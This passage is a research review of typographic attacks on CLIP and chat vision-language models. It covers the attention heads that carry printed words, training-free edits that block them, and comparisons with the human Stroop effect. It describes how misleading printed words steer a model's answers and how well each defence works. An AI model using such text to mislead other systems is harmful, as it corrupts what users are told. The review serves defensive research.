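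This one-point loss is much smaller than the projection's 6.4-point loss on ImageNet, although the encoders differ and choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Information about written words may be easier to remove while separate attention heads are still transmitting it than after the encoder has combined everything into one embedding.

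## The attention heads that carry written words into CLIP's output

Information about the word "iPod" can reach CLIP's final embedding only if attention heads copy it from the patches with lettering to the class token. If a few heads do most of this copying, switching them off should weaken the word's effect. This would avoid having to separate the word from the apple in the finished embedding, which is what a projection does.

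### How a word reaches the class token

The output that one head adds to the class token is

o = Σ_j A_j·v_j

where A_j is the share of attention that goes to position j and v_j is the value vector there. A head passes on a word if it gives much of its attention to the lettering and the value vectors at those patches contain information about the word.

The attention heads that carry written words into CLIP's output are probably in the later layers. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels often holds only part of a letter, so earlier layers have to combine neighbouring patches before any patch vector can represent a whole word.

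To find the layers involved, Hufe and colleagues trained classifiers called linear probes to identify objects and printed words at every layer of five OpenCLIP transformers. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe did poorly in the first half of each model and then improved steeply.

They also compared the probes' accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Attention usually raised it for both probes, while the small network that follows usually lowered it, so they searched only among attention heads. A successful probe shows that the class token contains the word, but they had to change the heads to test whether the word affects CLIP's answer.

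### How Dyslexify chooses heads

Dyslexify, their method, first scores each head by how much attention it gives to lettering. Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and printed words at the bottom, across the lowest two rows of patches. The score of head i in layer ℓ is

T_iℓ = Σ_x [ Σ_(t in text) A_t(x) / Σ_t A_t(x) ]

where x runs over the pictures and t over the patches. The attention that the class token gives to itself doesn't count. Divided by the number of pictures, the score is the average share of a head's attention to patches that goes to the lettering. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would give about 14% to two rows.

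A few heads in ViT-B scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the model. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers with these heads.

Because the words were always at the bottom, a head that favours the bottom of every picture would also score highly. The top-ranked head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, does respond to text. It gave more attention to patches when a photograph had a printed word, and among the unaltered photographs, those that drew the most attention contained watermarks or copyright tags. But a high score alone doesn't prove this for the other heads, so Dyslexify also tests what happens without each one:

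1. Rank all heads by score and start with an empty list, called the circuit.
2. Switch off the next head together with those already in the circuit. Measure accuracy on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and on copies with misleading words.
3. If accuracy on the copies doesn't improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy on the ordinary photographs is now at least one point below that of the original model, stop.
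5. Otherwise, add the head to the circuit and return to step 2.

Switching off a head means leaving its output out of the sum that updates the class token. If z is the state of the class token and C the circuit, the attention step becomes

z′ = z + Σ_(i not in C) o_i

The heads in the circuit still write to the patch positions, and the model's weights don't change. The search took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one GPU, but the edited model runs no slower than the original.

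### Results with the heads switched off

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit. The reading test is IIIT5K, in which the model chooses from a short list of words.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Objects, printed misleading words | Objects, RTA-100 | Objects, no added words | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
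| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Hufe and colleagues report that the circuits contain between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads. They assume 12 heads per layer in every model. This is correct for ViT-B, but the larger encoders have 16. If the error affects only the total head count, the circuits in the larger encoders contain a smaller share of the heads, from about 3% to 8%. If they searched only 12 heads per layer, they missed a quarter of the candidates in those models.

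A second experiment by the same team helps show how much of the effect passes through these heads. They used OCR software to find the printed words and blurred them, which raised ViT-B's accuracy from 46.9% to 68.5%. Dyslexify achieved 92% of that gain on ViT-B, and between 67% (ViT-g) and 88% of the gain from blurring on the other four encoders. It gained less than blurring on all five, so some of the word's influence remains after the edit, especially in ViT-g.

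The team also varied the strength of the edit by setting the share of attention that the class token gave to itself in these heads and scaling its attention to patches to fit, rather than removing the heads' output. The more attention they moved away from the patches, the less the printed word affected the answer. Moving attention back made the attack stronger. This is better evidence of cause than the probe results, because the edit changed only the flow of information through the chosen heads.

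Ordinary object recognition fell only slightly, by at most 1.7 points (ViT-L on photographs of aircraft). Reading fell much more, by 12 to 31 points in the table, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using the edited models where reading matters. But ViT-bigG still picked the right word more than half the time, so other heads must also carry information about lettering.

The method was also tested on WhyLesionCLIP, a model built on ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, adding misleading words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the circuit raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on the same pictures without added words stayed at about 84%.

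### Scoring what a head passes on

A head can attend to lettering without passing on much information about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore scored heads by both their attention and their value vectors in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They examined only the last 20% of layers in the same five kinds of encoder.

Their method draws random directions u in the space of a head's output. For each direction, it calculates how the head's output along u would change if patch j received slightly more attention:

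g_j = A_j·(v_j·u − o·u)

More attention to one patch means less for the others, so g_j is positive only if the patch contributes more along u than the head's current average. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to lettering but all its value vectors are the same. Dyslexify's score would be 0.6, but g_j would be zero for every patch because the lettering patches contribute the same as all the others.

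If m_text is the mean of the positive g_j over patches with text, counting negative ones as zero, and m_other the same mean over the other patches, the score for one direction is

m_text / (m_text + m_other)

The final score averages this over many directions and pictures. The method selects heads that score at least about one standard deviation above the mean for their layer.

Averaged over random directions, the positive part of g_j is proportional to A_j·|v_j − o|, the attention to a patch multiplied by the distance between its value vector and the head's output. The score therefore mostly measures how strongly a head attends to the lettering and how much the value vectors there differ from the head's output. Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which will happen to line up with a concept such as writing, but the method doesn't depend on finding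 such a direction. This may be why repeated runs with new random directions gave nearly the same results.

The search takes less than a minute and needs no object labels, only 1,280 pictures with added words. The words appear equally often along each of the four edges, so a head can't score highly just by attending to the bottom. Liu and colleagues edit a selected head by making the class token attend only to itself, so the head adds only information the class token already had.

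### Agreement between the two methods

The two studies had three test sets in common, and the unedited encoders scored almost the same in both. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged across the five encoders, alongside Dyslexify's published results.

| Test pictures | Unedited | Dyslexify | Concept localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 55.1 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| Photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | 51.3 | 70.7 | 78.7 |
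| PAINT | 54.8 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-100, no added words | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

The newer method did better on average, though with ViT-L, Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% to 68.9%) and PAINT (76.4% to 68.9%). Liu and colleagues report an average advantage of 6.1 points, based on their own rerun of Dyslexify on a small sample of pictures. The advantage is 4.6 points in the published results shown in the table.

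Even that figure is uncertain. When the same group, Liu and colleagues, reran Dyslexify for *Label-Free Localization*, it scored 64.4% with ViT-g on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues. The concept-localization paper reports 75.6% for the same combination. Dyslexify's results may depend heavily on the pictures used to choose the heads, so it is hard to say how much better the newer method is.

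Both methods restore many correct answers by changing a small number of heads. In the concept-localization study, editing four heads in ViT-H raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, with no loss on ordinary pictures. Editing 15 heads raised it to 76.3%, and editing 24 did not raise it further.

Dyslexify and Liu and colleagues don't fully agree on which heads matter. The head that Dyslexify ranks first in ViT-B is in layer 6, outside the last 20% of layers that Liu and colleagues searched. Liu and colleagues' edit still protected ViT-B slightly better than Dyslexify's on all three sets of photographs, so there must be more than one set of heads whose removal blocks much of a word's influence.

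### Routes through earlier layers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced the connections between parts of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 instead of treating whole heads as units. They ran the model on a picture with a misleading word and, one connection at a time, replaced the signal with the one from the same picture without the word. If the answer hardly changed, they removed that connection from the circuit. They did this for 13 words known to be effective in attacks.

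To weaken a circuit, they calculated the average difference in each component's output between pictures with and without the word, then subtracted it during processing. With large printed words, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet pictures without added words fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the words were in a border around the picture, the edit worked about as well but lowered accuracy on pictures without added words by 7.2 points.

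Changes to early layers also lowered the success rate, while changes to random circuits of the same size did not. This is consistent with the evidence for late heads, because an early change could damage the representation of the letters in the patches before a late head copies it. The late heads are therefore only the last part of a longer route. Since Żukowska and colleagues built their circuits from 13 chosen words, the same edits may work less well on other words.

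### Whether the heads do anything else

Switching off any large group of heads could change CLIP's answers, so a fair test needs a comparison with random heads. Hufe and colleagues did not report one, but Liu and colleagues did in *Label-Free Localization*. For each of the five encoders, they drew 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the selected set.

On pictures with misleading words, their selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The random sets had an average effect of at most 7.9 points, which was negative in three encoders. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, but some random sets did surprisingly well, and the best one in ViT-bigG came within 0.2 points of the selected heads.

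In the small encoder ViT-B/16, some of the supposed text heads seem to respond to borders in general, not just to text. When Liu and colleagues scored its heads using pictures with blank borders, the ranking predicted the effect of switching off each head almost as well as a ranking based on words (correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57). In ViT-H/14, rankings based on borders without text predicted the effect poorly.

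If these heads have other uses, one option is to switch them off only when needed. *Label-Free Localization* does this by switching off a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. For one way of selecting heads, this reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but also lowered accuracy on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues from 82.4% to 76.8%.

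Neither paper by this group measured how much reading ability the edited CLIP encoders lost. Their tests on ordinary pictures covered only object classification, so the heads could matter for other tasks, such as recognising a brand from its logo.

### Edited encoders in chat models

Dyslexify edits only what the heads write to the class token, but LLaVA and similar chat models use the patch vectors. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the benefit for these models, and they did not test their encoders in a chat model.

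In the concept-localization study, Liu and colleagues edited the vision encoders built into seven chat models. Some of these encoders have no class token, so they scored the heads by their output at the first patch, in the top left corner. They then set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions about objects in pictures with misleading text, at three levels of difficulty.

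Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in three Qwen3-VL models and by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two Gemma 3 models. Two InternVL3.5 models gained 0.2 points or less. These gains, which the paper's abstract calls substantial, are much smaller than the 12 to 23 points that CLIP encoders gained on RTA-100.

A comparison in *Label-Free Localization* weakens the case further. In Gemma 3, switching off random heads from the same layers helped as much as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. Switching off the selected heads did better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166, and Liu and colleagues tried just one random set per level. They do not claim that their selected heads are better than random ones in chat models. In InternVL3.5, their edit changed the number of correct answers by no more than three at any level.

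CLIP's class token is a bottleneck that these chat models don't have. Their language networks directly receive the patches that contain the lettering, so a word can reach them even if no attention head copies it elsewhere.

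## How far the effect resembles the human Stroop effect

People also find it hard to ignore a written word, and psychologists have studied this since the 1930s. Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks with the Stroop effect in 2021, and other researchers have since given the psychologists' tests to CLIP and chat models. The results resemble human results in some respects, but CLIP gives wrong answers where people mostly just slow down.

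### Interference in people

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) gave students lists of colour words printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue. The students took much longer to name the ink colours than to name the colours of plain patches, but hardly longer to read the words aloud than to read the same words in black.

People usually still name the right colour when the word conflicts with it. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times in Laterally Connected Self-Organizing Maps* (2025) describes the typical result as slower responses and more naming errors. Psychologists call the difference in response time or accuracy between congruent and incongruent trials the congruency effect.

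A word can interfere in this way only with people who can read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews how language affects perception and reports that learning to read reorganizes the parts of the brain that process vision.

Picture–word interference, a related effect, is closer to a typographic attack than the Stroop effect is. People are slower to name a pictured object when another object's name is printed on it, and related words slow them more, so "cat" on a picture of a dog causes a longer delay than "chair" does. Lemesle and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, take this as a sign that language and vision interact closely in people.

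### Automatic reading and pathway strength

One explanation for the one-sided interference is that skilled readers can't help reading. On this view, reading is an automatic process, which is fast and involuntary and needs no attention. Naming a colour is a controlled process, which is slower and takes deliberate effort. The teaching chapter *Learning and Automaticity* describes a test that psychologists based on this idea. If process A interferes with process B but B doesn't interfere with A, A is automatic and B is controlled.

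By this test, colour naming is controlled when the competing task is reading, but MacLeod and Dunbar found in 1988 that it is automatic when the competing task is naming shapes. It could not be both if automaticity were a fixed property of a process.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, proposed that automaticity is a matter of degree. Their model is a neural network with one pathway for words and another for colours. They argue that a process seems more automatic when its pathway is stronger, and that training strengthens the pathway. People have practised reading words far more than naming colours, so the word pathway is stronger. Attention can strengthen the colour pathway or weaken the word pathway, depending on the task.

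A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this produces both the slowdown and the asymmetry. Suppose the word pathway has strength 3, the colour pathway has strength 1, and attention reduces the irrelevant pathway to a fifth of its strength. Each pathway supports one answer, and the response time is 1 divided by the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

| Task | Support for right answer | Support for wrong answer | Lead | Time |
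|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour of a plain patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Name the ink of a conflicting word | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.50 |
| Read a word in black | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Read a word in conflicting ink | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.36 |

The conflict makes colour naming two and a half times slower but reading only 7% slower, although attention weakens the irrelevant pathway by the same proportion in both tasks. Without attention, the word would outweigh the colour by 3 to 1 in the ink-naming task. The LibreTexts chapter *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model* similarly says that people need control from the front of the brain to support the weaker colour response.

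Several findings suggest that this control can vary. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) describes one, conflict adaptation, in which people handle an incongruent trial better if the previous trial was also incongruent. The word and the ink are no different the second time, so how the person handles the task must have changed. Adjustable pathways explain this more easily than a reading process that attention can't influence.

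### Colour words in CLIP

Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a Stroop test with labels of the form "My favorite word, written in the color ___". CLIP can't spend more time on difficult pictures, and it had a very high error rate on incongruent ones.

Arias and colleagues measured the effect with the same large set of pictures that they used to study neurons. They first checked that CLIP could name colours, using simple shapes on plain backgrounds. When both the shape and its background were colourful, CLIP gave the shape's colour 83.4% of the time. When a grey, black or white shape was on a colourful background, CLIP nearly always named the background's colour instead. CLIP can therefore recognise colours when there is no text, but its difficulty with grey, black and white could add some errors to a Stroop test.

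With colour words on a white background, CLIP chose the written colour for 81.1% of the pictures and the ink colour for 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, which added a third competing colour, it chose the ink colour for only 2.35%.

Arias and colleagues also tried five ways of phrasing the labels on the coloured backgrounds. The table shows how often CLIP chose each colour, in percent.

| Form of the label | Written colour | Ink colour | Background colour |
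|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in {} font" | 59.5 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| "My favorite word, written in the color {}" | 61.0 | 2.0 | 37.0 |
| "The color of the background is {}" | 59.6 | 1.7 | 38.6 |
| The colour name alone | 77.1 | 1.1 | 21.8 |
| "The text says {}" | 85.2 | 0.8 | 14.0 |

CLIP chose the written colour about 26 percentage points more often when the labels described what the text says than when they described the font. But labels about the font and labels about the background produced almost the same answers. A person asked about the font and then about the background would give different answers for nearly every picture. CLIP seems to have responded mainly to the colour names in these labels and only a little to which part of the picture they described.

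### Asymmetry and legibility

Teker and colleagues tested both reading and ink naming on the same pictures. They printed each of ten colour words in all ten colours on a white background, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent pictures. The models were CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a small version of SigLIP 2, with ten labels for each task.

| Incongruent pictures | Correct word | Correct ink |
|---|---|---|
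| CLIP | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 100% | 5.6% |

Both models made no errors on the congruent pictures. On the incongruent ones, SigLIP 2 named the ink correctly less often than the 10% expected from guessing. Conflicting ink hardly affected CLIP's reading, but conflicting words greatly reduced its accuracy at naming colours. People show an asymmetry in the same direction. On a larger set of 23,338 pictures with varied backgrounds and colours, CLIP read 99.5% of the words correctly and named 15.9% of the inks correctly.

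The SigLIP 2 result looks surprising because Westerhoff and colleagues found the original SigLIP encoders fairly resistant in the sticky-note test, but the two tests measure different abilities. In the sticky-note test, an object such as a clock stays visible next to the note. A Stroop picture contains only letters, and the ink colour is a property of those letters. A model that recognises objects well beside lettering may still be poor at recognising the colour of lettering.

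Teker and colleagues reduced the contrast between the letters and the background to test whether the effect depends on legibility. The table shows CLIP's choices on incongruent pictures.

| Contrast | Written colour | Ink colour |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Medium | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Low | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Letters the same colour as the background | 0% | 100% |

The 12.2% at high contrast is lower than the 20.0% in the main test, perhaps because the labels were worded slightly differently. Even so, CLIP followed the word less as it became harder to read, and it named every colour correctly once the letters had disappeared. Making the type so large that it ran off the edge of the picture also weakened the effect.

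SigLIP 2 behaved less regularly. Its answers hardly changed with the size or weight of the type. At low contrast it favoured the colour more often than the word, but when the letters matched the background, a tie was the most common result.

Words do not always dominate outside these simple pictures. Teker and colleagues also generated about ten realistic scenes with conflicting signals. CLIP's output followed the colour for a green sign reading "STOP" but the word for a red "EXIT" sign. The researchers suggest that the more noticeable cue dominates, but the scenes were few and differed in many ways at once.

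Xie and Alanwar compared the way models weigh conflicting signals with a rule that people roughly follow. An ideal observer gives more weight to a reliable source than to a noisy one. For a written cue with variance σ_t² and a visual cue with variance σ_v², the weight of the text is

w_t = (1/σ_t²) / (1/σ_t² + 1/σ_v²)

If each cue is weighted by the inverse of its variance, text with four times the variance of the visual cue gets a weight of 0.2. Six vision-language models gave more weight to more reliable cues, but they adjusted the weights only 11% to 82% as much as this rule requires, and many answers simply copied the text.

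This rule applies when both cues carry information about the same thing. In a Stroop test, the word carries no information about the ink colour, so its ideal weight is zero even when it is perfectly legible. CLIP relies more on the word at higher contrast, which would make sense if the word were evidence of the colour, as it often may be in ordinary captioned pictures.

### Whether the word's meaning matters

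Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled, meaningless strings of letters in the same font and ink. CLIP then gave the ink colour for about 78% of 500 pictures. In another 10%, its answer matched both the ink colour and the colour name that the string resembled. In only 5.6% did it answer with a different colour whose name the string resembled. SigLIP 2 chose the labels for the ink 67% of the time and the labels for the text 28%.

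A second control suggests that a word interferes because it matches one of the available answers, rather than because of its meaning. Teker and colleagues printed the made-up word "zarp" in all ten colours and added "zarp" to the list of colour labels. CLIP chose "zarp" every time, even though the word has no meaning.

The scrambled strings were therefore harmless mainly because they were not on the list of labels. The nonsense-string test by Materzyńska and colleagues showed that CLIP can match a picture of letters with the same letters in a label, and this is enough to produce a Stroop error. The "zarp" test shows only that meaning isn't necessary. Knowledge of colours could still add to the effect of a real colour word. Separating its effect from that of letter matching would require words that mean a colour without matching any label, such as "scarlet" with "red" among the options.

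Picture–word interference tests the role of meaning in a different way. Lemesle and colleagues printed related and unrelated words on photographs and counted how often each kind changed CLIP's label. The added words changed many answers, but related words did not interfere more than unrelated ones, so CLIP lacks one of the best-known features of the human effect.

This result seems to conflict with the attacks by Wang, Zhao and Larson, which succeeded more often when each picture was paired with a word that CLIP already scored as similar to it. One possible reason is that CLIP's similarity differs from relatedness as people judge it, since their method paired a pizza with the name of a snake. Another is that the printed word may have too strong an effect for relatedness to matter. If printing "cat" or "chair" on a picture of a dog raises that label's score by far more than the gap between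 it and "dog", the answer changes with either word, and any difference in their starting scores would not show.

Lemesle and colleagues' finding also limits what we can infer from neurons that respond to both a thing and its name. If shared meaning were the main source of interference, we would expect related words to interfere more than unrelated ones.

### Words and inks in CLIP's embedding space

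Teker and colleagues looked in CLIP's image embeddings for the cause of the asymmetry. They first compared each incongruent picture's embedding with the names of its two colours, without a phrase around them. The embedding was closer to the written colour for 87 of the 90 pictures.

Next, they made ten pictures of plain colours, ten of colour words in grey and ten of coloured words. For every pair of pictures within a set, they calculated dissimilarity as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Adding words to colours increased dissimilarity much more than adding colours to words did, so changing the word moves the embedding further than changing the ink colour.

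They then tried to change CLIP's answers by editing the embeddings. For each concept, such as red ink or the word "RED", they averaged the embeddings of pictures that contained it, keeping only the positions where the numbers varied little from picture to picture. If μ_source and μ_target are two of these averages, the edited embedding is

E′ = E − μ_source + μ_target

An edit from red to blue counted as a success if the result was more similar to the label for blue than to the label for red.

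| Edit | Success rate | Average final lead of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | +0.0934 |
| Ink | 36.67% | −0.0017 |
| Both | 100% | +0.1172 |

The vectors from one word to another had an average length of 6.36, while those from one ink colour to another averaged 2.99. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79, so each does little to distinguish one colour from the others. Their shorter length alone can't explain why the ink edits failed, because doubling it did not help and made the results less stable.

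These measurements fit the pathway account well. CLIP represents words with longer and more distinct vectors than ink colours, much as the human word pathway is stronger than the colour pathway. Training on parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image, could have served as the equivalent of reading practice.

Some details of the method weaken the comparison, however. Teker and colleagues report scaling the embeddings to length 1, but the published lengths must come from unscaled embeddings, because the difference between two averages of length-1 vectors can't be longer than 2. Only the ratio of the published lengths, about 2.1, is therefore easy to interpret. According to the main text, the averages include all pictures with a given ink, whatever the word, but according to the appendix they include only congruent pictures. The word and the ink always agree in congruent pictures,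 so averages from them could not separate the two.

Teker and colleagues acknowledge that the ink edits may have failed for another reason. If CLIP spreads information about ink over many positions, their averages may have missed part of it. In that case, the result shows that ink is harder to edit with this method, but is weaker evidence of how much information CLIP has about ink.

### Chat models and the ambiguous question

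Teker and colleagues also tested six chat or captioning models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked five of them, "What color is the word in this image?" LLaVA did best, giving the ink colour for 54.4% of incongruent pictures. InstructBLIP gave it for 28.9%, and Kosmos-2 never did. BLIP-2 gave both colours in 31.1% of its answers, as in "The word BLUE is written in red". GIT, a small captioning model, gave neither colour for 18.9% of pictures.

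The question can refer to either the ink colour or the colour that the word names. Teker and colleagues chose this wording on purpose and compare it to the ambiguity in the human task. But participants in a Stroop experiment know that they have to name the ink, and they find this hard to do. A chat model that answers "blue" when shown the word BLUE in red may have thought the question was about the word, so we can't count every such answer as a failure to resist the word.

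The questions for the sixth model, Qwen2-VL, clearly asked for the ink colour. It was right for 31.1% or 60.0% of the incongruent pictures, depending on the question, and other wordings gave 24% to 97%. These figures don't fit the appendix results, in which only 13% of Qwen2-VL's answers and 12% of LLaVA's gave the ink colour. For LLaVA, the difference may come from the version, since the appendix mentions 1.5 and the main test used 1.6.

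Larger and more recent studies use clearer instructions. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on 4,410 questions with congruent or incongruent signals. The questions included Stroop tests, flanker tests (identifying a central symbol while ignoring its neighbours) and photographs with misleading words. Across the standard versions of these tasks, mean accuracy was 85.2% on congruent pictures and 56.7% on incongruent ones.

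They also asked models about both the word and the colour in the same Stroop pictures. For 37 of the 43 models, accuracy on the two tasks differed by less than five points. The average gap in favour of reading was 8.4 points, so a few models must have had very large gaps. Most of these chat models therefore lack the human asymmetry, at least in accuracy. But people would often be accurate on both tasks too, and the asymmetry would appear in their response times.

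Results were more uneven for photographs with misleading words. Models averaged 82.0% on questions about the word and 72.1% on questions about the object, and 35 of the 47 did clearly better on the word. Reading may be easier than recognising some objects, so this gap doesn't measure interference by itself, and the drop in accuracy from congruent to incongruent pictures is better evidence.

### A question inside the picture

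*What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking the same question. In the standard version, the prompt was "What color is the text?" and the image showed only the coloured word. In the embedded version, the image also contained the question, in black letters above the coloured word, and the prompt asked the model to answer the question in the picture. The table shows how often some of the 16 models gave the written colour.

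| Model | Question typed | Question in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 34.5% | 53.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% |

All 16 models followed the word more often when the question was in the picture than when it was typed. With the typed question, every model in the main results except Qwen3-VL-Plus gave the written colour at most 13.5% of the time, much less than in the tests with the older chat models.

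Despite these low rates, the models named the exact ink colour in only 1.5% to 11.5% of cases in the standard version. Zhao and colleagues used 59 colour names, including shades such as navy and denim, and counted "blue" as wrong for navy. To separate poor colour vocabulary from interference, they selected pictures whose ink a model had named correctly in the standard version and examined its answers to the embedded version. Five models together gave the written colour in 51.9% of these cases. The margin of error is wide, from about 35% to 67%, because each model had only 14 to 23 such pictures per level of difficulty.

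Flipping the word or masking part of it usually reduced these errors, as we would expect if they come from reading. But the errors could instead come from the layout. With "What color is the text?" directly above "RED", a model may take the second line as the answer to the first, as a person might. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models understood the question, since they rarely gave the written colour in the standard version, but that version had no line of text that looked like an answer.

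### Signs of control

Wang, Li and colleagues see a human pattern in how models of different sizes performed. Small models did much worse on incongruent pictures than on congruent ones, while the largest did about equally well on both. When the researchers made the tasks harder by adding a second conflict to each picture, small models performed at chance on both kinds of picture. Large models scored above chance on congruent pictures but below chance on incongruent ones.

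Wang, Li and colleagues treat the number of parameters in a model as the counterpart of the time a person has before responding. In experiments that force people to respond at a set moment, they can only guess in the first 200 milliseconds or so. A little later, they do well on congruent trials, but the misleading signal pulls them below chance on incongruent ones. After about 400 milliseconds, the interference falls sharply.

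The curves have similar shapes, but the human curve follows the same people as their processing continues, while each point on the model curve is a separate model. Larger models often also have better training data and more instruction tuning, so size may not be the cause of the improvement. On the hardest tasks, even the largest models didn't recover as people do with enough time. The results do show that a misleading signal can mislead a model only if the model processes it, as the undertrained CLIP encoders in the sticky-note test also suggest.

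Hu tested 13 open chat models for conflict adaptation. Each picture contained two coloured words, and Hu instructed the model to ignore the words' meanings and name the two ink colours in order. In 12 of the 13 models, the probability of the correct second colour was higher when the first word was incongruent than when it was congruent, as in people. The exception was a Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion parameters, which got every answer right and had little room to improve.

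Again, a simpler explanation is that conflict in the first word makes the task clearer, which Hu accepts is possible. If the first word is "RED" in red, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink. If it is "RED" in blue and the model has written "blue", its own answer contains an example of the correct task. The model also receives both words in a single picture, whereas people in these experiments finish one trial before they see the next.

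Hu's second experiment is better evidence of something like control. In InternVL 3.5, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active on the second word when the first word was incongruent. The table shows how often the model wrongly answered with the colour spelled out by an incongruent second word, before and after Hu set these features to zero.

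| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Answers to congruent second words hardly changed. The features therefore helped the model name the ink when the word conflicted with it, as attention does in Cohen and colleagues' model. But they were also active in many other contexts, and without them the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, so they may help it follow instructions in general.

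The table brings together the features of the human effect and their counterparts in the two families of models.

| Feature | People | CLIP and SigLIP 2 | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Words disturb colour naming far more than colours disturb reading | Same direction, very strong | Small or absent in most models with Stroop words, clearer with objects |
| Legibility | No comparable test in these studies | CLIP follows clearer words more; SigLIP 2 is less regular | Masked or flipped words usually mislead less |
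| Meaning | Related words disturb picture naming more | Related words no worse in CLIP; a nonsense word wins if it is a label | No comparable test in these studies |
| Response time | Longer on incongruent trials | Fixed, with errors instead | Fixed for each token, with a less probable right answer |
| Control by instruction | People usually succeed in naming the ink | Changing the label's wording has little effect | Ranges from weak to complete, depending on model and wording |

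### Whether reading in a model is automatic

An automatic process is usually defined as fast, unintentional and independent of attention. By these criteria, reading in CLIP is no more automatic than colour naming or anything else the image encoder does. The encoder performs the same sequence of operations for every picture of a given size, so it takes no longer to process "RED" in blue than "RED" in red. It also produces the embedding without access to the labels, so no question can stop it from processing either the letters or the ink colour.

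The idea of relative strength still applies, because it doesn't depend on time or intention. If a picture's score with a label is the sum of a visual term and a reading term, a label about ink could in principle favour the visual term, much as attention favours the colour pathway in people. Arias and colleagues' results suggest that labels do this poorly, and Teker and colleagues' measurements suggest that the ink part of the picture's embedding is already weak. CLIP therefore resembles the invented Stroop model with almost no attention, where the word outweighs the ink colour by 3 to 1.

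This also explains why the same conflict slows people down but makes CLIP less accurate. In a system that gathers evidence until one answer is far enough ahead, a small lead for the ink color gives a slow but correct response. CLIP compares its scores once and gives whichever answer is ahead, however small the lead, so it is wrong whenever the word leads. The self-organizing maps in *How the Stroop Effect Arises* are designed to produce response times, so they model the human task more closely in this respect, although they can't label photographs.

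Chat models allow more control, because the question can affect which information from the picture reaches the answer. They also make a new pass through the network for every token. A one-word answer leaves no extra passes for resolving a conflict, but a model that writes out its reasoning first could use more tokens on incongruent pictures than on congruent ones. That token count would be a closer counterpart to response time than the number of parameters is.

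Researchers could also test the pathway-strength explanation by retraining CLIP. If reading dominates because captions gave the model so much practice at it, training it on many captions that name the colour of lettering instead of repeating the words should reduce the asymmetry or even reverse it. Lin and colleagues have tested the effect of less reading practice, and found that models trained on fewer pictures with text read less well.

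## How chat models choose between written words and visible evidence

CLIP compares a picture with candidate labels in the same way whatever the user wants to know. A chat model receives a question with the picture, and the question can show whether the user is asking about the object or the writing. The model can also mention both in its answer, while zero-shot classification with CLIP returns a single label.

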